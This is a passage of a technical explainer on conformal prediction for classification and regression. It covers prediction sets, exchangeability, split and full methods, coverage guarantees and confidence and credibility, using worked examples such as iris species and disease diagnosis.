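# Conformal prediction for classification and regression: prediction sets with guaranteed error rates

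## Classifiers, regressors and the idea of a prediction set

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a machine-learning model's single answer with a set of answers that has a guaranteed error rate. The user chooses in advance how often the set may miss the truth, such as one time in ten. The method works with any trained model, from linear regression to a large neural network, and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. It does assume that past and future cases are exchangeable. Most problems with conformal prediction come from this assumption or from the fact that the guaranteed error rate is an average.

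### What a model outputs

Classifiers and regressors learn from examples that pair an input (a patient's symptoms, an image, a loan application) with the correct answer, or label. A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list of labels. A regressor gives a number, such as an estimate of a child's bone age from an X-ray.

*Machine Learning* (Gammerman, 2025), a 1996 lecture reissued with notes, describes an early medical classifier. It used the records of 6,387 patients in Scotland with abdominal pain, each with 135 yes-or-no symptoms and one of nine diagnoses. The best version of the program diagnosed 74% of new patients correctly, compared with 76% for consultants and 61% for junior doctors. An overall accuracy figure helps a hospital choose a program, but it is much less useful to a doctor treating one patient, because the program names a single disease whether the case is clear or close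 to guesswork. A regressor's single number has the same problem. An estimated bone age of nine and a half years may be accurate to within a month or wrong by three years.

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives a smaller example, in which a patient has one of four diseases, A, B, C or D. A basic classifier outputs only B. A probabilistic classifier gives B a probability of 75%. How much this improves on the basic classifier's output depends largely on how the 75% was calculated.

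A neural network usually computes its scores with the softmax function. The last layer produces one unrestricted number for each label. Softmax raises e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of them all. For example, if the last layer gives 0.5, 3, 0 and 1.4 for diseases A to D, the exponentials are about 1.65, 20.09, 1 and 4.06. Their sum is about 26.8, so the softmax scores are about 0.06, 0.75, 0.04 and 0.15. The scores look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to one, but the calculation does not make them match how often the diseases occur. Doubling the four raw numbers raises B's score from 0.75 to 0.95. If this is done for every patient, the ranking of the diseases stays the same for each one, so the classifier gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes.

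The doctor would like the 75% to be calibrated. A calibrated probability matches the frequency of the event among the cases that received that probability. Bellotti and Zhao imagine a weather service that puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days of a year. If rain falls on 38 of those days, or 76%, the forecasts match the frequency of rain. If it falls on only 20 of them, the service is unreliable. For a model f that gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome Y from an input X, *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for repairing such probabilities after training, writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value of p. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where rain falls on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

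Softmax scores are often not even calibrated. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that many models, including modern neural networks, are uncalibrated after training. The usual fault is overconfidence. For example, an image network for recognising pictures of vehicles in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gave scores too close to zero and one. Calibration also varies with the type of network, which a user can't tell from the score alone. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers, a newer design for images, are better calibrated than the older convolutional networks.

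### A set in place of a single answer

A conformal predictor gives a third kind of output for the same patient, the prediction set {B, D} at a 95% confidence level. The doctor can then order a test that distinguishes B from D. The set is correct if the patient has B or D, and wrong if the patient has any other disease, such as C.

The 95% is not a sum of softmax scores, since those of B and D make only 0.90. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat the scores as a rough notion of uncertainty that may be badly wrong. In the most widely used version of the method, the cut-off for entering the set depends on how the model scored the true answers in a calibration set, a batch of labelled cases held back from training. (The calibration set has a confusing name, because its purpose here is to fix that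 cut-off and not to produce calibrated probabilities.)

Some vocabulary is needed before going further. The significance level, written α, is the highest error rate that the user will accept, and the confidence level is 1 − α. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer or, when someone counts the results afterwards, the share of sets that did contain it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the aim as

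P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new input, Y its true answer and C(X) the prediction set. Choosing α = 0.1 therefore asks for coverage of at least 90%. The probability in this formula averages over all the patients who might walk in and over the luck of which past cases went into the calibration set, and statisticians call it marginal coverage for that reason. Conditional coverage is coverage among cases that have something in common, for instance patients over seventy. A method can reach 95% in the marginal sense and fall well short of it for the over-seventies.

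A method can achieve high coverage just by producing large sets. One that always outputs {A, B, C, D} always includes the correct disease and so meets any α, but it gives the doctor no information. Conformal prediction comes close to this when the underlying scores are worthless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to keep the guarantee. With four diseases and α = 0.05, each disease is then included with a probability of about 95%, and the sets contain 3.8 diseases on average.

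So coverage alone isn't enough to judge a predictor. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2008) distinguish validity, meaning that the sets contain the truth as often as promised, from efficiency, meaning that they are small enough to be informative. Conformal predictors are valid as long as the method's assumption holds, so one compares them by the size of their sets, typically the mean number of labels, rather than by accuracy as with ordinary classifiers. Smaller sets are better unless they are empty, because an empty set can't contain the true label.

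The two goals conflict, and α sets the trade-off between them. The sets for any one patient are nested, because a smaller α can add labels but never removes one. The patient above might get {B} at 80% confidence, {B, D} at 95% and {A, B, D} at 99%. At 100%, the set always contains all four labels, whatever the symptoms.

With a regressor, the prediction set is normally an interval, and its size is measured by its width instead of by the number of labels. The entire number line is a valid but useless interval. A poor regressor gets wide, possibly infinite, intervals because they have to allow for its errors. Prediction intervals are much older than machine learning. Shafer and Vovk recall a rule that the statistician R. A. Fisher gave in 1935 for an interval with a 95% probability of containing the next number in a series. Fisher's rule requires the numbers to come independently from a normal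 distribution (the bell curve), which is a much stronger assumption than conformal prediction needs.

### Exchangeability

Data are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable. In conformal prediction, the data include both the past cases and the new one. Shafer and Vovk give the example of a bag of five tiles numbered 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, which are drawn at random, one at a time, without replacement. The numbers can come out in 30 different orders, each with probability 1/30, so the sequence is exchangeable. The draws are not independent, because the 3 cannot be drawn twice. Independent draws from one fixed distribution, the case most users have in mind, are also exchangeable, so exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition.

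Conformal prediction uses the fact that no position in the sequence is special. The first and last tiles each have a 2/5 probability of being a 4. If the last tile stands for the new patient and the others for past patients, the past patients are a fair guide to the new one.

Now suppose the same person looks into the bag and lays out the tiles from lowest to highest. The order 3, 4, 4, 7, 7 has probability one and the other 29 orders have probability zero, so the tiles are no longer exchangeable. The last tile is always a 7, although three of the four tiles before it are lower. Prices that climb year after year are not exchangeable for the same reason. A change in who supplies the data also breaks exchangeability. Bellotti and Zhao describe a credit-scoring model built from a lender's existing card holders, who are mostly male and on average old, for use on applicants who are younger and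 include more women. The applicants come from a different population, so a guarantee that rests on the card holders need not hold for them.

### P-values

Conformal prediction uses p-values from hypothesis testing to decide which answers enter the set. For example, a test of whether a coin is fair might toss it ten times and get nine heads. A fair coin gives nine or more heads with probability 11/1024, or about 0.011. This is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. A test that rejects the hypothesis whenever the p-value is at most α will reject a true hypothesis with probability at most α. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common unfair coins are.

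Conformal prediction tests each candidate answer as a hypothesis. For a new patient, it tests disease A, then disease B, and so on. It measures how badly each disease fits the symptoms with a number called a nonconformity score, and keeps the diseases whose p-values exceed α. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) formally defines each hypothesis as the claim that the past cases and the new case, with the candidate answer filled in, are exchangeable.

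### Where the method came from

Guarantees of this type go back to Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 published a way to compute, from a sample, a range that captures a stated share of any continuously distributed population. Statisticians call such ranges tolerance regions. The simplest one runs from the smallest to the largest value in the sample. A fortieth observation lands between the extremes of the first 39 with probability 38/40, or 95%, because each of the forty values is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. Abraham Wald extended the construction to several variables in 1943 and John Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947, according to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022). *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) explains that these regions are special cases of conformal prediction, though Wilks's original range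 used no input that could narrow it for a particular case.

The modern method grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London, on the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Gammerman objected in the 1996 lecture that this gave a black-and-white picture, with no grey area for points near the boundary. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) addressed this by trying both labels on each new point and deriving a measure of confidence from the results. In a test on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data, their procedure made five errors in 100 and the ordinary support vector machine made one, so they kept the ordinary machine's answers and attached their own confidence figures. A version with p-values had appeared by 1999, and a version that fits the model only once appeared in 2002. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal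 predictor" in December 2003. Angelopoulos and Bates, who give these dates, credit Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues with making the method popular in the United States. Tibshirani and colleagues write of an "explosion of interest" among statisticians and machine-learning researchers over the last ten years or so. *The Washington Post* used the method in the 2020 presidential election to estimate how many Democratic and Republican votes were still outstanding.

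## How conformal p-values produce a set and why its error rate is bounded

Two main methods compute the p-values that determine which answers a prediction set includes. Full conformal prediction, the original method, refits the model for every candidate answer. The widely used split conformal prediction uses a calibration set and fits the model only once. Older papers call them transductive and inductive conformal prediction, respectively.

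### Full conformal prediction

Take n labelled examples and a new input whose answer nobody knows yet. For a candidate answer y, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Add the new input to the data with y as its answer, which makes n + 1 examples.
2. Fit the model to all n + 1 examples.
3. Compute a nonconformity score for each example, such as the distance between its answer and the model's prediction.
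4. Count the examples whose score is at least as high as the new one's, including the new one itself, and divide by n + 1. This is the p-value of y.
5. Keep y if the p-value exceeds α.

Then do the same for the next candidate.

Shafer and Vovk reprint a data set from 1900 that is small enough to work through by hand. Emanuel Czuber's students drew balls with replacement from an urn of six, numbered 1 to 6, and counted how often ball 1 came up in every 100 draws. Their first 19 counts ranged from 10 to 22 and averaged 16.53. The task is to predict the twentieth count. There are no inputs, so the average can serve as the model and the distance from the average as the nonconformity score.

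Suppose α is 0.05 and the candidate for the twentieth count is 23. Adding 23 to the data raises the average to 16.85, so its score, the distance from the average, is 6.15. Only one of the earlier counts, the 10, is further away, at 6.85. Two of the 20 scores are therefore at least 6.15, and 23 stays in the set because its p-value, 2/20 or 0.1, exceeds α. With 24, the average is 16.9 and the new score is 7.1, the highest of the 20. The p-value falls to 1/20, which does not exceed α, so 24 is excluded. At the lower end, 10 is included and 9 is excluded, so the prediction set is every whole number from 10 to 23. Fisher's rule, which assumes a normal distribution, gives 10 to 24 for the same data. The actual twentieth count was 16, which is in both sets.

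The method trains the model on the new example with a candidate answer that is probably wrong because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, models tend to fit their own training examples better than new ones. If a neural network has memorised its training data, the old examples all score close to zero, and a new example scores higher even with its true answer. The true answer would then get a tiny p-value far too often. Adding the new example to the training data removes this difference, at least when the candidate answer is correct.

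The fitting procedure also has to give the same model whatever order the examples come in. A procedure that gave extra weight to the most recent examples would favour the new case, which always comes last.

### Split conformal prediction

The split version avoids the overfitting problem by comparing the new case only with the calibration set, whose examples the model has never seen. From here on, n is the number of examples in the calibration set. The p-value of a candidate answer is

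p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the new case, as in the full version. The split version is a special case of the full one, with a scoring rule fixed beforehand without using the n + 1 examples.

Suppose nine calibration patients have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.85. Each score is one minus the softmax score the model gave the patient's true disease, as in Angelopoulos and Bates's introductory example. A new patient has one of three diseases, to which the model gives softmax scores of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

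| Disease | Softmax score | Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.62 and 0.85 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | none | 1/10 = 0.1 |

At α = 0.2 the set is {A}. It excludes B because B's p-value equals 0.2, and a label's p-value must exceed α for the label to be included. At α = 0.1 the set is {A, B}, and at α = 0.05 it is {A, B, C}.

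Nobody needs to compute these p-values in practice, because a single cut-off gives the same sets. Write s for the candidate's score. The candidate is out when p ≤ α, which means that the number of calibration scores at or above s, plus one, is at most α(n + 1). The other calibration scores are below s, so this is the same as having at least (1 − α)(n + 1) calibration scores below s. A count is a whole number, so the requirement can be rounded up to

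k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ stand for rounding up. At least k calibration scores are below s exactly when the k-th smallest of them is. The set therefore contains every answer whose score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score.

With nine scores and α = 0.2, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.62, so the prediction set includes A, which scores 0.45, and excludes B, which scores 0.65. With α = 0.1, k is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.85, so the set also includes B. The split version takes only a few lines of code because the user can store the threshold and apply it to every later patient.

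The threshold is computed with n + 1 because one that covers only a share 1 − α of the n calibration scores is slightly too low. With 100 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the correct rule picks the 91st smallest score and gives 90.1% coverage, while using n picks the 90th and gives 90/101, or 89.1%. The difference matters more with little data. With the nine scores above and α = 0.05, using n picks the largest score and returns {A, B} with a nominal confidence of 95%, but coverage is only 90%.

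### The smallest usable calibration set

In that last case the correct rule gives k = 10, but there are only nine calibration scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label, however badly some of them fit. The p-values lead to the same result. None can be lower than 1/10, so no label can be excluded at α = 0.05.

In general the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). To exclude anything at all, this must be no larger than α, which gives

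n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The minimum is 9 calibration examples for α = 0.1, 19 for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001. The same limit applies to the full version, so Czuber's 19 counts were just enough for 95% confidence. A very low target error rate therefore requires many labelled examples, however good the model is.

Using the minimum number of calibration examples isn't a good idea either. The threshold is then the highest calibration score, so one freak case or mislabelled image can make every later set large. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a moderate number of examples and give 500 as an illustration.

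### Why the error rate is at most α

To prove the bound for the split version, we assume for now that no two scores are equal. We consider the n calibration scores together with the score of the new case paired with its true answer. We can't compute this last score when making the prediction, because the true answer is unknown, but we need only its rank among the others.

The cases are exchangeable, and the same fixed rule scored each one, so the scores are exchangeable too. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, with probability 1/(n + 1) for each rank.

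The set contains the true answer when the new score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score, or in other words when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. That has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The nine patients' calibration scores leave ten gaps where the tenth patient's score can fall: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. Eight of these gaps lie below the eighth-smallest score, so the coverage at α = 0.2 is 8/10. This is the probability over drawing all ten patients together, when each gap is equally likely. Once the nine scores are known, the tenth may be more or less likely to fall between 0.62 and 0.85 than between 0.10 and 0.12.

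The full version needs one more step because its scores depend on the candidate answer. For coverage, only the true answer matters. With that candidate, the n + 1 examples are the real data, which are exchangeable. A model that ignores their order scores them all in the same way, so their scores are also exchangeable and the argument continues as before. The models fitted to wrong answers affect the size of the set, but not whether it contains the true answer.

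The guarantee holds even when scores are tied. For any n + 1 scores, the p-value of each is the share of scores at least as high. Among the scores with p-values of at most α, the lowest has at most α(n + 1) scores at or above it, counting itself and all the others in the group. The group therefore fills at most a share α of the n + 1 positions, and an error occurs only if the new case is in it. Since the new case is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 positions, the probability of an error is at most α.

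The proof relies only on exchangeability and on a scoring rule that treats the new case the same way as the calibration cases. The requirement on the scoring rule is easier to violate than it looks. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a user who has two trained models, computes a threshold for each, and keeps the model with the smaller errors on the calibration set. The guarantee no longer holds for the chosen model, because the choice depended on its performance on the calibration cases but not on the new one. Its calibration scores are likely to understate its errors on new cases slightly. Comparing the models on separate data before calibrating avoids this problem.

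### How far coverage can exceed the target

A method with a guarantee of at least 90% might in principle cover 99% of cases and give needlessly large sets. Without ties this can't happen on any scale that matters. The coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), and rounding up adds less than one to k, so

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%, which is close to the 90% target. With nine examples, coverage can be much further from the target. For example, a target of 85% gives k = 9 and a coverage of 90%.

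Ties between scores can push coverage well above 1 − α. Suppose a classifier outputs only a label, and the nonconformity score is 0 for that label and 1 for every other. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the threshold is usually 0, so the set contains only the predicted label and coverage is about 95%. If it is right 85% of the time, the threshold is usually 1, so the set contains every label and coverage is 100%. Coverage misses 90% in both cases because the set can only contain one label or all of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general upper bound on coverage that adds the probability of a tie between the new score and any other.

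Random tie-breaking removes the excess. The user draws a number ξ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and counts each tied score as ξ instead of 1:

p = (number of higher scores + ξ × number of equal scores) / (n + 1).

The new score equals itself, so it also adds ξ to the count. With this p-value, coverage is exactly 1 − α for any exchangeable data and any number of ties. In the example with nine patients, disease C now has the p-value ξ/10. At α = 0.05, the disease stays in the set when ξ is above 0.5 and drops out otherwise, so a label can drop out half the time even when the calibration set is below the minimum size.

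The drawback of randomisation is that the same patient can get different sets on different days. The set can also be empty. A's p-value becomes (2 + ξ)/10, so at α = 0.25 a draw of ξ below 0.5 removes even A, the best-fitting disease. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, people usually leave randomisation out. With continuous scores and a few hundred calibration examples, omitting it loses almost nothing.

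### What full and split prediction cost

Suppose a hospital wants prediction sets for 1,000 new patients, each with one of four diseases. The full version fits 4,000 models, one for each combination of patient and disease. If every score came from its own model, it would need n + 1 times as many, which is the count Angelopoulos and Bates give. The split version fits only one model, which makes it the practical choice for a large neural network.

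In regression every real number is a candidate, so it is impossible to try them all, but some models allow a shortcut. In ordinary linear regression, every prediction changes linearly with the candidate y. The p-value can change only at values of y where the new case's error is as large as an old example's. Each old example gives at most two such values, so solving 2n simple equations yields the exact set. The same method works for ridge regression and nearest-neighbour regression, and a more complicated version works for the lasso.

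For other models, people usually try a grid of values and fill in the gaps. This generally works well, but the proof no longer covers it, because the answers tried for the new case all come from the grid while the old cases keep their exact answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that rounding the old answers to the same grid before fitting restores the guarantee. A coarser grid needs fewer fits but makes the model less accurate.

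The split version divides the labelled data between training and calibration. With 200 labelled patients, it might train on 100 and calibrate on the other 100, whereas the full version uses all 200 for both. A model trained on half the data is usually worse, which makes its prediction sets larger. This loss is small when labelled examples are plentiful but can be large when they are scarce.

Cross-conformal prediction is a compromise between full and split conformal prediction. The user divides the labelled data into K folds and fits K models, each on all the folds but one. Each model scores the examples in the fold left out of its training, as well as the new input with the candidate answer. This gives n comparisons, one between the candidate and each labelled example. The candidate stays in the set if its score is strictly higher in fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) of them. The method uses every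 example for both training and calibration, and the same K models serve for all later inputs.

Cross-conformal prediction has a weaker coverage guarantee, roughly 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α. With 400 examples in ten folds and α = 0.1, the proven minimum coverage is about 76%. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the factor of two with a sports tournament. If ten teams have a fixed order of strength and the stronger one always wins, only four of them can win six or more of their nine games. Without a fixed order, wins can form cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), and seven teams can win six games if each beats three of the other six and all seven beat the remaining three. Cross-conformal prediction compares scores from different models, so its comparisons can also form cycles, and too many examples can look unusual at once.

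The jackknife+ applies the same idea to regression with one example per fold. For each labelled example, the user fits a model without it and records the model's absolute error on that example. The same model then predicts the answer for the new input, and the user adds the recorded error to this prediction to get an upper value and subtracts it to get a lower value. This gives n upper values and n lower values. The interval runs from the k-th largest lower value to the k-th smallest upper value, with k as before.

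The plus sign distinguishes the jackknife+ from the ordinary jackknife, which puts the typical leave-one-out error around the prediction of a model trained on all n examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which the ordinary jackknife's interval never contains the true answer. The true answer is always 0, and the algorithm predicts 0 when it has an even number of training examples and 1 when it has an odd number. With 101 examples, each leave-one-out model trains on 100 and makes no error, so the interval has zero width. The final model trains on all 101 and predicts 1, so the interval contains only 1. No sensible algorithm behaves like this, and for algorithms whose predictions barely change when one example is missing, a slightly widened jackknife interval has nearly the intended coverage.

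| Version | Model fits | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 | 1 − α |
| Cross-conformal with K folds | K | 1 − 2α, less a term of at most 2/√n |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α |
| Full | one per candidate, for every new input | 1 − α |

In practice, both compromises generally achieve coverage of about 1 − α. A user who needs guaranteed 90% coverage from the jackknife+ has to set α to 0.05, which widens the intervals.

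### The set as an inverted permutation test

The p-values above come from the permutation test, an older statistical tool for checking whether the order of data matters. The tester chooses a statistic and computes it for the actual order and every possible reordering. The p-value is the share of all these orderings whose statistic is at least as high as that of the actual order. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering is equally likely, so the p-value is at most α with probability at most α.

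For conformal prediction, let this number be the nonconformity score of whichever example comes last. In the example with nine patients, adding the new one makes ten cases, which have 3,628,800 possible orders. Each case comes last in 362,880 of them. For disease A, three cases have scores of at least 0.45, so one of these comes last in 1,088,640 of the orders. That is a share of 0.3, the p-value in the table. Because the scores do not depend on the order, we can get the same share by counting how many of the ten scores are at least 0.45.

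Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the model is required to ignore the order of its data only to save computation. If the model depended on the order, the user could still get a valid set by running the full permutation test. For Czuber's 20 numbers, that would mean checking about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

The prediction set consists of all the candidates that the test does not reject. Statisticians call this inverting the test. The set misses the true answer only if the test rejects it, which happens with probability at most α. Textbook prediction intervals for linear regression also come from inverting a t-test, assuming normally distributed errors.

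Tibshirani and colleagues state the hypothesis under test as exchangeability, where many other authors write "the new answer is y". In classical testing theory, a hypothesis is a claim about a probability distribution, and exchangeability is such a claim, so theorems from the 1930s to the 1950s apply directly to conformal prediction. One consequence, already familiar to specialists, is a limit on guarantees for individual inputs. Another is universality, which means that any method whose sets have coverage of at least 1 − α for *every* exchangeable distribution must be a conformal predictor.

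The proof starts with any method of this kind. An ordering of n + 1 examples is bad if the method, given the first n examples and the last input, produces a set that misses the last answer. Drawing any fixed n + 1 examples in random order gives an exchangeable distribution, so the method's guarantee applies and at most a share α of the orderings are bad. Now consider a permutation test that assigns 1 to bad orderings and 0 to the rest. A bad ordering gets a p-value equal to the share of bad orderings, which is at most α, and any other ordering gets a p-value of 1. The test therefore rejects exactly the answers that the method leaves out, so inverting the test gives the method's sets. If the method also ignores the order of the past examples, its sets are determined by a simple count over n + 1 scores.

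The score in this proof is a 0 or a 1 that just records what the method did, so the theorem doesn't help in designing a predictor. It does show that no approach outside conformal prediction can give the same guarantee with equally few assumptions. Even the jackknife+ is a conformal predictor in this sense, at significance level 2α.

The theorem requires a method to be valid for every exchangeable distribution, so validity for independent draws alone is not enough. For example, a method that uses some randomness might see two tosses of a coin with unknown bias and err 15% of the time when they differ and 5% of the time when they match. Independent tosses differ at most half the time, whatever the bias, so the overall error rate is never above 10%. But if the two results are drawn without replacement from a bag containing one head and one tail, they always differ, and the error rate is 15%.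 The method is valid at α = 0.1 for independent tosses but not for all exchangeable pairs, so the theorem does not cover it.

Given universality, the user only has to choose the score. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, for independent draws, the average set is smallest when each answer's score is one divided by its probability given the input (its probability density, in regression) and ties are broken at random. In practice the user has to estimate these probabilities, and a better estimate tends to give smaller sets.

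## What confidence and significance levels say about a prediction

A 95% confidence level describes the procedure that produces the prediction sets, before anyone has seen the data, and is not the probability that a particular set is right. For the patient scored against nine calibration cases in the last section, the set at 95% confidence is {A, B, C}, which contains every disease and so is certain to be right. At 70% confidence, α is 0.3, which equals A's p-value, so even A drops out. The set is then empty and certain to be wrong.

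Shafer and Vovk explain the difference with a bet. Someone who gives an event a probability of 95% should be willing to take either side of a bet on it at odds of 19 to 1. If a predictor's coverage is exactly 95%, its user can safely offer these odds before the data arrive, but may want to withdraw the offer once the set is known. If the set is empty, an opponent can stake 1 against it and is certain to win 19. If it contains all the labels, an opponent can stake 19 on it and is certain to win 1.

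The same problem can arise when a set is not obviously right or wrong. Fisher called the 95% for his prediction interval a "fiducial probability" and seems to have believed that an opponent who knew the earlier numbers could not profit by betting at those odds. G. K. Robinson showed in 1975 that this was false. Most scientists who use Fisher's methods now follow Jerzy Neyman, who called the 95% "confidence" because it is a full probability only before the data are observed.

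### What a probability for one patient would require

A confidence level is easily mistaken for the probability that a particular prediction set is correct. Bellotti and Zhao write of the set {B, D} at 95% confidence that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". For this to be true of a particular patient, 95% of patients with the same symptoms would have to have B or D. Coverage would then have to hold for each input separately, which no method can guarantee without further assumptions about the data. A doctor whose model gives correct probabilities for each disease could add those for B and D, but the total might not be 95%.

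The 95% guarantee is an average over all patients, so the set {B, D} can be right less often than that among the patients who receive it. Suppose 80% of patients get a set with one disease, which contains their true disease 99% of the time, and the other 20% get {B, D}, which contains it 79% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79, or 95%. A doctor who reads {B, D} as 95% certain would expect it to miss the true disease in 5% of these patients, when it misses it in 21%.

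Jessica Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* lists this reading first among misconceptions from medical papers. One example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends conformal prediction as a source of personalised measures of uncertainty. The confusion is understandable because the method does use the patient's own symptoms to build the set. A safer statement is that the procedure captures the true disease for at least 95% of patients. When a reader suggested that a set containing both of two groups means only that the case "cannot be classified" at the chosen level, Hullman accepted the wording.

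### The iris example

Shafer and Vovk give a small classification example that produces the full range of prediction sets. The botanist Edgar Anderson measured 50 plants of each of two iris species, setosa and versicolor. Shafer and Vovk drew 25 of the 100 plants at random and used the sepal length and species of the first 24 to predict the species of the 25th. Its sepal length was 6.8, the longest in the sample. Versicolor tends to have longer sepals, so almost any method would predict versicolor, but it is less clear how confident one should be in that prediction.

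Their simplest nonconformity score is a plant's distance to the nearest plant of its own species divided by its distance to the nearest plant of the other species, with distance measured as the difference in sepal length. The setosa nearest to the new plant has a sepal length of 5.5, a difference of 1.3, and the nearest versicolor has a length of 6.7, a difference of 0.1. If the new plant is a setosa, its score is therefore 1.3/0.1, or 13. Only one other plant scores that high, a versicolor with a length of 5.0. Some setosas have the same length, so the denominator of its score is zero and the score counts as infinite. Two of the 25 plants therefore score at least 13, which gives setosa a p-value of 2/25, or 0.08.

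If the new plant is a versicolor, its score is 0.1/1.3, or about 0.077. Seven other plants have higher scores, so the p-value of versicolor is 8/25, or 0.32. These two p-values determine the prediction sets at several levels.

| Confidence level | α | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | {setosa, versicolor} |
| 92% | 0.08 | {versicolor} |
| 80% | 0.2 | {versicolor} |
| 67% | 0.33 | empty |

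The plant was a versicolor, so the 95% set is correct, but it is uninformative. The 67% set is empty, so it would be wrong whatever the species.

### Confidence and credibility

Instead of choosing one level, the user can report the best-fitting label with two numbers. The *confidence* in the label is the highest confidence level at which the set contains that label alone, which is one minus the second-largest p-value. The *credibility* is the lowest α at which the set is empty, which is the largest p-value. For the iris, the report is versicolor with a confidence of 92% and a credibility of 32%. (The terms are easy to mix up. The user chooses a confidence level in advance, whereas the confidence in a label comes out of the data.)

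If the reported label is wrong, the true label's p-value is at most the second-largest p-value. So when a wrong label is reported with at least 92% confidence, the true label's p-value is at most 0.08, which happens at most 8% of the time. That 8% is a share of all predictions, including those with lower confidence, so it does not make versicolor 92% probable. If only one prediction in ten reached 92% confidence, most of those could be wrong and the bound would still hold.

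Low credibility indicates that no label fits the case well. In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) give the example of a letter shown to a program that has learned only digits. Every digit fits badly, so the second-largest p-value is low and confidence is high, but credibility is low too. A badly written digit can have the same effect. In their experiment with US postal data, the program classified one handwritten 6 as a 4 with 98.9% confidence and 1.4% credibility. They suggest trusting a prediction when its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is at least about 5%. If the data are exchangeable, this rule seldom rejects a case for low credibility, because credibility is the largest p-value, which is at most 0.05 in no more than 5% of cases.

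Credibility also depends on the score, so a low credibility means that the case is unusual for one particular method. The iris has a credibility of only 32% with the nearest-neighbour score because no other plant in the sample has its sepal length of 6.8, while 17 of the 25 plants have exactly the same length as another plant of their species and so score zero. Shafer and Vovk also tried the distance from the average length of the species, which gave the same plant a confidence of 96% and a credibility of 8%. A score from a support vector machine gave it a confidence of 92% and a credibility of 100%.

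With more than two labels, confidence and credibility don't identify the other plausible labels. Gammerman and Vovk describe a patient with abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. Dyspepsia, the correct one, had a p-value of 80.6%, followed by cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) with 5.7%. The short report would be dyspepsia with a confidence of 94.3% and a credibility of 80.6%. The set at 99% confidence also contains appendicitis and pancreatitis, which a doctor might want to rule out. In regression, the short report is useless because numbers very close to the best one fit almost equally well, so the confidence is usually zero.

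### How often single-label sets are right

One flower isn't enough to test whether the sets are right as often as promised, so Shafer and Vovk repeated the exercise with 1,000 random samples of 25 plants, using a 92% confidence level and all three scores.

| | Nearest neighbour | Species average | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both species | 795 | 477 | 762 |
| One species, right | 164 | 441 | 195 |
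| One species, wrong | 32 | 33 | 42 |
| Empty | 9 | 49 | 1 |
| All sets: share right | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Single-label sets: share right | 84% | 93% | 82% |

All three scores meet the 92% target overall, and two exceed it because they often produce ties. But a botanist would probably ignore the sets that contain both species and act only on those that contain one. With the nearest-neighbour score, these single-species sets were right only 84% of the time.

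The reason is that a set with both species can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the remaining sets. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the exact error rate for problems with two labels. If the overall error rate is exactly α, it is made up of the empty sets, which are always wrong, and the wrong single-label sets:

α = P(empty) + P(single) × (error rate of single-label sets).

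Rearranging gives

error rate of single-label sets = (α − P(empty)) / P(single).

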